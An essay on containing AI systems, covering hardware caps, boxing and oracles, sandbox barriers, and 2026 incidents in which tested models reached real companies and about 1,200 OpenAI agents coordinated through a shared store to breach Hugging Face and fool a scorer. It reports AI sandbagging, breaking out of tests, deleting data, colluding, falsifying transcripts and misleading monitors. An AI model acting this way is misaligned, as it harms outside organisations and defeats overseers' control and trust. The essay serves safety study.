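A cap can therefore easily make the AI useless, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that perhaps no AI could show general intelligence under constraints as heavy as theirs. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom worried that an AI with too loose a cap could improve itself until it escaped control. Raising the cap gradually and testing the AI at each level helps only if the AI shows its abilities honestly. An AI that understood the procedure could perform badly on purpose until its keepers had given it enough hardware.

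Its keepers could also partly undo the slowdown by running many copies. Suppose the AI runs at a tenth of its full speed, and a fifth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence. A single slowed AI takes ten times as long as an unslowed one. Ten slowed copies can share the remaining four-fifths, so they take 2.8 times as long (2 for the sequential steps and 0.8 for the rest). Even a million copies would take at least twice as long. Phil Trammell applies similar reasoning to automated AI research in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. To get the full benefit of a slowdown, keepers have to cap total computing power as well as the speed of each copy.

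### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, through better algorithms and training data. They account for these gains with effective compute, the actual amount of computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, after t years a fixed cap on computing permits g^t times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

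*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates g at about 3 a year for running models. The estimate starts from the fall in the price of a given level of benchmark performance, uses only openly available models to exclude the effects of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. At that rate, a fixed cap permits 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective computing after three years.

In December 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind arrived at about sixfold for training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and related it to training compute F:

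C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more computing, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, came from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Over three years, it fell by a factor of about 216, eight times the earlier answer.

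The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the higher figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, so after three years a fixed cap might permit anywhere from the same amount as at the start to 125,000 times as much.

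Later estimates have not narrowed this down. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher number by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, including levels that other models had reached long before.

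For a very tight cap, all of these figures may be too high. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. With small computing budgets, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. Some of the measured progress therefore depends on growing computing budgets, which an AI under a fixed cap wouldn't have. But their experiments used tiny models and left out most improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for the bulk of the gains.

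| Estimate | Gain per year | Effect on a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets | under 1.5× | under 4× |
| *The Price of Progress*, running models | 3× | 27× |
| Ho and colleagues, training | 6× (1× to 50×) | 216× (1× to 125,000×) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1,000× (8× to 125,000×) |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60× | 216,000× |

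Capability rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, so 216 times as much effective compute does not make an AI 216 times as capable. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods add about 0.3 points a year to an AI's score on their capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so three years of progress under a fixed cap would cover most of the gap between them. At the ends of their range, 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, the three-year gain would be under a third of that gap or nearly one and a half times it.

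Something like this has already happened to the 10-gigabyte storage limit. Hunyuan-4B, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, has 4.2 billion weights and fits into 8.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In data collected by Epoch AI, it scores 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which has an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, scores 31%. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to specific benchmarks, so these scores probably overstate Hunyuan's ability relative to GPT-4's.

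A memory limit may restrict an AI's knowledge for longer than it restricts its reasoning. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that the number of weights needed for a given performance on five benchmarks halved about every 3.3 months. If that continued for three years, the same performance would need only about 1/1,900 of the memory. But Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded, and found no clear improvement over time among models of the same size. A model can't work out such facts, so it has to store them. This gives some support to Trazzi and Yampolskiy's worry about Wikipedia, though a memory limit achieves little if the AI can look things up online.

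All these calculations concern a cap on one AI's hardware, whether its keepers choose the cap or officials order it under the law. Slowing the whole industry would be a different policy, and might also slow the search for better algorithms. If only one AI is capped, everyone else can continue that search. The capped AI would probably contribute little to it, because the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports.

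If the keepers freeze the AI's software along with its hardware, the cap stays as strict as it was, but the AI soon falls behind its competitors and its owners will want to update it. Each improvement they install then requires a lower hardware cap to hold the AI at the same level. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, an AI that started on 216 chips would be down to one after three years.

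## Sealing an AI off from networks

Limiting an AI's hardware works only if the AI can't use other computers, so most proposals for confining an AI also cut it off from networks.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed an extreme form of this isolation in a 2009 talk on the "singularity", a runaway process in which AIs design ever smarter AIs. He wanted the singularity to be "leakproof", happening entirely inside a simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. The second rule refers to the pill that lets people leave their simulation in the film *The Matrix*, and it means that nothing an AI does inside its world should let it out.

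An AI confined to a simulated world could act freely without affecting anything real, and people could watch it in many different settings before deciding whether to release it. Simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. Simulating a simple world and running the AI's mind as a separate program would take less. If the AI examined its simulated body, it would find no brain, which would make it harder for the AI to change how it thinks.

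Chalmers ruled out external input because an AI that had read enough human writing could work out how its watchers think and then behave in whatever way would make them release it. Even the design of its world would contain clues about the designers.

He conceded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. People gain nothing from an AI they can't observe, and whatever they observe can influence them. He thought a superintelligent AI that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He expected the method to give people some time to study earlier, weaker AIs, and he considered it safer than giving them physical bodies. If people disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to switch it off, because he thought that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

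### Yampolskiy's protocol

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats Chalmers's ideal as a problem in computer security, which he calls the AI confinement problem. The task is to keep an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only if its keepers have authorised the exchange. This restriction covers both legitimate channels, which the designers built for communication, such as a screen, and covert channels, which they never expected to carry a message. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to signal in Morse code.

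His protocol grades communication by how much information it lets through, from unrestricted contact to none. Counting bits is one way to compare the grades. An answer chosen from n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so "yes" or "no" carries one bit. A probability given to three figures has about 1,000 possible values and carries about 10 bits. A page of 2,000 characters carries perhaps 2,000 bits, if English text holds roughly one bit per character. An AI limited to yes or no would therefore need about 2,000 answers to send out one page of persuasive text, and somebody outside would have to know how to decode them.

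Yampolskiy would also restrict what people may ask. A "safe question" is one that a human could answer without the AI's help, given enough time. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and with no reason to prefer either, asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who guesses will start with the wrong one half the time and lose three years, so a truthful answer saves a year and a half on average. If the AI lies, the scientist is no worse off than after an unlucky guess. A group of experts would check each question beforehand, and only unintelligent programs with no power to release the AI would handle contact with it.

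The cancer example is persuasive because the worst outcome of a single answer is mild. A long series of answers is riskier. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow more than a million combinations, and an AI that understood where each combination led could choose the one that suited it. Each answer might do no more harm than bad luck would, but together the answers could advance the AI's plan. Few important questions seem to have just two equally likely answers, and keepers who had benefited from narrow answers would be tempted to ask for fuller ones. Simple programs can be manipulated too, since hackers regularly exploit flaws in them. Yampolskiy thinks that long-term confinement is unlikely to work, but he hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

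### Getting useful answers out of a sealed AI

An AI that sends nothing out is useless, but every useful answer changes what somebody does and so gives the AI some influence over the world. The usual compromise is an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes several ways an oracle could still do harm. It could promise its keepers an end to poverty and disease in return for its freedom, or give them a technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. People have acted out an AI's attempts to persuade a keeper to release it over text chat. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded three of five volunteers to release him, and Justin Corwin had mixed results in 26 further games. Bloom and Multicore note in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Yudkowsky's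 transcripts remain unpublished, so nobody can check what persuaded his volunteers.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* still favours building oracles over AIs that act for themselves. Physical confinement rules out many means of escape, especially those that require the AI to manufacture something. Simple barriers may work better than sophisticated ones, since an AI might hack an electronic lock but can't break through a wall if it has no limbs. An oracle is also easier to specify, because people who disagree about politics and religion could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, but would want very different things from an AI that acts on their behalf.

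Keepers can also check the AI's answers by asking only questions that they could solve themselves with enough effort, then picking some at random and solving them in full. They must choose which to check after the AI has answered, so that it can't behave well only on those questions. If a thousand randomly chosen answers are all true, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers are false.

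This is good protection if one false answer does little damage. But among a million answers, a rate just under 0.3% still allows almost 3,000 false ones. If the AI gives a single deliberately harmful answer in that million, a check of a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The oracle's keepers would therefore need to check the specific advice they plan to follow before doing anything drastic. This is sometimes easy. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a simple program can check it line by line if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. Checking whether a new drug is safe takes much longer, and by the time anyone can check whether an economic policy had the promised effect, it is usually too late.

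Another design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the AI's reason for manipulating its readers. The keepers hide randomly chosen answers from everyone, and a program later scores them against what happened. The AI is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer. This is partly motivation selection, since it depends on the AI caring only about that reward. It also works only for questions whose answers a program can score, such as what the price of wheat will be next month.

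### What the barriers block

Engineers mostly separate an AI from the outside with air gaps, firewalls and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. They often call such an isolated software environment a sandbox.

| Barrier | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | All network traffic | Whatever people carry across it, covert signals, and tampering with equipment on the AI's side |
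| Firewall | Connections that its rules forbid | Anything sent over a permitted connection |
| Virtual machine | Direct access to the real computer's files and hardware | Attacks on flaws in the virtual machine's software, and any network connection it has |

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the expectation that careful research teams will test an artificial general intelligence thoroughly before using it, and so will need somewhere safe to test it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy set out what such a container should do. They looked up the security records of the main virtual machines and sandboxes and found that researchers had discovered critical flaws in every one within the previous two years, with new flaws appearing at a rate that suggested many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix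 all the flaws that are easy for people to find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired software to withstand something smarter.

They also explain why unplugging the network cable isn't enough. An AI behind an air gap can still falsify its test results, interfere with the programs that monitor it, or hide a copy of itself in the hardware, where it would survive the end of the test. The team testing it could then conclude that the AI was safe and connect it to the internet.

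Babcock and colleagues mainly recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in series so that harm requires all of them to fail. The safeguards should be of different kinds, because one flaw might otherwise defeat them all. Internal barriers should keep the AI from disabling, or even learning about, its tripwires, which are tests that trigger a shutdown. They propose light, medium and heavy containment, the last of which would limit the AI to messages too simple to manipulate anyone. They also want independent experts to have years to look for weaknesses. The container has to work with the tools that AI researchers already use, since a researcher who finds it too awkward may disable something essential to get round a limitation. Even with these safeguards, they regard the container as a place to test and improve an AI, not as a way to control one permanently.

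A complete air gap is especially difficult for today's largest models because they run on many chips in data centres, and outside firms usually test them over a network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that a test environment have no internet access but allows one outside connection, to the model itself. An environment that testers call sealed is therefore often closer to a firewall with one opening, and someone has to set it up correctly.

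### The breaches in Irregular's tests

In 2026 it emerged that AI models from four companies had broken into real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The security firm Irregular supplied all the tests. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this.

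Anthropic started reviewing test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, involving six runs. In August it found another incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed a breach in an Irregular test, separate from the Hugging Face case, and that Meta disclosed one the next day.

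Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, but the breaches became public only in September. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had told all four AI labs in late July and regards the breaches as a single issue.

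| Model | What it reached | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Systems of outside organisations | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but continued in all four runs, copying user data and deleting records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public registry of Python software, 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security company's database | Decided that the internet was a simulation and continued |
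| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's online application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| OpenAI model | A real website with the same name as the fictional target | Mistook the site for part of the exercise |
| Meta model | Another company's online service | Altered the company's internal systems, according to press reports |
| Google Gemini | Three companies | Stopped each time it realised that the company was real, according to Google |

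The companies blamed the way the tests were set up. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes Google's case to a misconfiguration by its testing partner, and Meta gave the same explanation for its own. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was unintentionally available. The firm also said, in The Business Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That seems accurate, if incomplete, because the models reached the internet over an open connection.

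But an open connection doesn't explain why a model would attack a company that it knew, or could have known, was real. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now also blames the models' recklessness in pursuing a task and their biased reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion lets them continue.

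Most of the evidence for this comes from rerunning the incidents. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates may not carry over to the real world, because a model that thought it was in a simulation would have been right.

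The internal research model had stopped its attack on its own, but it continued in most of the reruns. So the misconfiguration let the models out, and the damage they did then depended on their behavior.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, which, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune, made it the second leading AI company to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. It admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for outside testers add several more:

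- Testers must verify before every test that the environment is sealed.
- Before the real test, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Testers must confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The model's instructions must forbid it to use the internet. Telling it that there is no internet gives it a reason to treat real systems as fake.
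- A monitor must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also searched recent tests that had used its own sandboxes. It found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox, but several in which models had used a misconfiguration. None of these harmed outside systems. Irregular was therefore not alone in making this kind of mistake. Irregular promised a paper on how to run such tests securely, and Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president for security, said that the events showed how important it was to train powerful models to act responsibly.

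Monitoring would have caught most of the Claude incidents. However, when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated and harmless. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

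The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The Record reports that the model posed online as invented people, slipped harmful code into a software project outside the test, and tried to trick developers with deceptive emails. Sealing the environment would have prevented all of this. Some tests need a connection to be realistic, but the tester then has to rely on the model's own restraint and on whoever is watching it.

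OpenAI's incident of 20 September differed in that a barrier was in place. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got past a filter on its internet connections during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The agent reached far less than the models in Irregular's tests did, but the case is more worrying as a test of isolation because, unless the filter was badly set up, the agent overcame a control that was working as intended. OpenAI's models had done the same on the way to Hugging Face.

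### If the AI were superintelligent

The breaches in Irregular's tests are little evidence of whether an AI could break through a properly built barrier, since none of the models had to. They are better evidence of how reliably people build barriers. Breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though the true rate is uncertain because four of the six came from the same exercise. Even a rate that low could produce repeated breaches at a large company, given how many runs it carries out. A superintelligent AI would need only one such mistake, and people don't become more careful just because the AI they are containing is smarter.

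The mistakes also went unnoticed for months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident took about seven months to come to light. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

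Anthropic eventually found the attacks because its models had left a full record of them. None had tried to hide its actions, and Anthropic found no sign that any had goals beyond its exercise. A misaligned superintelligent AI that wanted to escape would have good reason to keep evidence of this out of its records. Mythos 5 misled a monitor apparently without trying to, which suggests that deliberate deception could be much more effective. If the AI hid the evidence successfully, a search of old transcripts would find nothing, and the search might come months after the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

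These cases can also be read more hopefully, because the mistakes that firms like Irregular need to avoid are ordinary ones. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the scrutiny these firms now face. Physically disconnecting the network would have prevented every breach in Irregular's tests, however clever the models were. It would have worked better than a software setting, because a person can see that a cable is missing. Even if total containment is impossible, as *Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues, physical disconnection is still worthwhile.

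Only an AI's developer can easily disconnect it from networks. To test a model behind a real air gap, a firm like Irregular would have to work inside the developer's data centre or take a copy of the weights to its own, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. Nearly all the model's customers also need a network to reach it. A developer could keep a new model disconnected during testing, and many of the arguments for isolation apply most strongly then, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. But the developer would eventually have to connect the model to earn anything from it, and would then lose the protection of isolation.

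## Keeping AIs apart from one another: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

An AI with no internet connection may still reach other AIs on its owner's computers. Companies run many at once, often thousands of copies of the same model, so some proposals would also stop AIs from communicating with each other. Separated AIs can't share information, divide up a job or agree on a plan. Their operators can also test one without alerting the others.

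Pooling discoveries matters most when a plan has several hard steps. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and any one agent (an AI that works through a task on its own) has a 1% chance of making each. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.12%. If they share their discoveries, only one of them has to make each, and the chance of success rises above 99.99%. These numbers are invented, and the actual gain would be smaller because real agents tend to get stuck in the same places.

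In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated connected themselves in this way.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It runs such tests before release to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. As in Irregular's tests, each agent had to capture a flag, but only by exploiting one particular flaw in a target program. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

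The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, which did not separate its users' activity, and some began leaving messages there.

They had done this before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An agent in a training run left the first request for help in the store on 12 May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic disabled the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. But the leaders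 in charge of incidents still did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, and they had a new message board by the next evening.

### From a message board to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed, using the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents thought and did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations.

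An agent started the main message board to get ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

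The agents organised themselves quickly. One with a large computing budget took over the founder's research and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but teach the group something. The agents had rules for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They also got in each other's way, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal.

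This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent obtained internal files from the company's servers, and by that afternoon another was running commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

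Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

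Both accounts are probably right about many of the agents, since most of them were looking for both a solution to their task and a way to fool the scorer. But the difference matters for keeping agents apart, because a task's solution helps only the agents working on that task, while a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them and so gave agents with unrelated tasks a reason to work together.

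The board also made the attack seem normal. Many agents recognised that it was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But most carried on, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

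Some agents would have misbehaved even if the separation had held. According to OpenAI, two of them independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July. But a single agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's files, and hundreds of others then used both. Isolation would probably have kept the number of intruders to a handful instead of 700.

### How OpenAI found out, and what it changed

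Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Agents had broken further into OpenAI's own infrastructure that day. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the store. AIs can therefore pass material to each other without running at the same time, so keeping them apart also requires clearing out what earlier ones left behind.

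On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day. It first described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

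Members of Congress responded with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, locked away its weights and removed the shared store from the research environment. By its report of 26 August, it had also made or begun several longer-term changes:

- High-risk code written by models must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation.
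- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that several agents share, so that none offers a way around those layers.
- Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. They should notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If the staff can't then establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
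- Unauthorised coordination between agents will become one of the triggers for OpenAI's emergency procedures.
- Training will teach agents to resist messages that reach them through unverified channels.

Isolating shared services addresses the cause most directly, because the agents' sandboxes were separate and the store connected them. The training, a form of motivation selection, would help if somebody overlooked another such connection. These measures did not prevent the breach of OpenAI's network filter on 20 September, though that breach involved no known message board.

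### AIs as checks on one another

Other proposals would bring AIs together to watch each other. The best argument for this is that people may not be able to watch them well enough. Turney (1991), in *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, reasoned that a super-intelligent machine could outsmart a human supervisor or a simple program, so another super-intelligent machine would have to inspect it. The July investigation shows that the problem arises well before superintelligence. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators, who had six days, say they could not have done the work in that time without AI.

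*Environments for killing AIs*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines several AIs on the internet that police each other. They have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves, and if one breaks the agreement, the others form a posse and take away its computing power, alter its code or delete it. To detect violations, they need a Monitor that can read and understand each AI's code. Every AI therefore counts as a rogue unless it can prove that the Monitor can follow what it does, so it has to slow down its messages and its changes to itself until the Monitor can keep up. The posse also has to control more computing power than a rogue could seize.

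Putting the burden of proof on the AI is sensible because the Monitor then doesn't have to decipher deliberately unreadable code. But the post leaves open how anyone could trust the Monitor, which might have to be more powerful than the AIs it watches.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raise further objections to relying on a balance among AIs. The AIs might collude, one of them might defeat the rest, or people might suffer in a contest between AIs even if no AI meant to harm them.

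Turney had already compared machines that guard each other to a pack of wolves trusted to protect sheep. The events of July make collusion much more plausible, because the agents cooperated within hours without being told to. But OpenAI had trained the main model for teamwork, and nobody had asked the agents to police each other. They might have behaved differently if it had been their job to report cheating.

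The investigation gives some evidence about using one AI to monitor others. Its AI analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst did not clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in the analyst's work, but they are not confident that they would have caught any. A monitor also needs accurate records, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests of how to fool the scorer.

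A balance of power would be fragile even among AIs that refused to collude. Suppose two start out equal, and one doubles its abilities every three months while the other takes four. After three years the faster one is eight times as capable. The posse is meant to prevent this by stopping any AI that improves too fast, but stopping one could itself be dangerous. *Environments for killing AIs* allows for physically destroying every machine the rogue has touched, and people may depend on those machines. Even without a fight, the agents in July put OpenAI's store out of action just by using it heavily.

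A safer arrangement is to let one AI inspect another without letting them work together. OpenAI has a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary tests on records from the July attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The reviewer needs to see what the agent does, but it only needs to send back a yes or no. The agent can still influence the reviewer, because the reviewer reads the agent's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitors in this way.

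Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent. If they are copies that overlook the same attacks, they will still miss 10%.

### What separation costs

Turney reports a colleague's suggestion to control superintelligent machines by organising them into committees, because a committee is much less intelligent than any of its members. If that were true of groups of AIs, we would lose nothing by separating them. The agents in the July breach did have some of a committee's faults, such as making confident forecasts from almost no data. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

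Companies want this kind of teamwork in their products. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch a few helpers, give each a part of the job and exchange information with them through an official tool. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, including two hours of steps that must be done in order. Eight agents that share the rest evenly can finish in three hours. A strict ban on communication would make the customer wait more than three times as long, although in practice coordination would use up some of the time saved.

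People could instead read the messages and pass them on by hand. This might be manageable for a few agents that exchange a few results. The July board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At a minute each, one person working 40 hours a week would need half a year to read them.

Isolation would disrupt useful work much less if companies separated teams instead of individual agents. Agents on the same job could then talk through a logged channel, while agents on different jobs could not talk. If the 1,200 agents were divided into 150 teams of eight, the chance that some team would succeed at the attack requiring three discoveries would be about 7%. That is far below near certainty but more than 50 times the risk with complete isolation, so a company would still want small teams and a monitor for each.

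Completely separating the ExploitGym agents would have had very few drawbacks, because each had its own task and no legitimate reason to talk to the others. OpenAI shared one software store among the runs mainly for convenience. To separate the agents, it would have needed to give each run its own copy of the store, or let the agents read the store but not write to it.

A company that trains its AIs to cooperate should also expect them to look for each other when they are supposed to be alone. OpenAI believes that its models' habit of improvising message boards grew out of training with the official tool, where cooperation helped them. In rare cases, agents also used improvised channels during training, and the training reinforced this. In one run that contributed to the main model, serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply, although unauthorised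 communication overall did not become much more frequent.

### Whether copies can be kept apart

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, and copies of one model might arrive at the same plan without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a department store may both head for the main entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of an AI have the same weights, so they should be much better than people are at guessing what the others will do.

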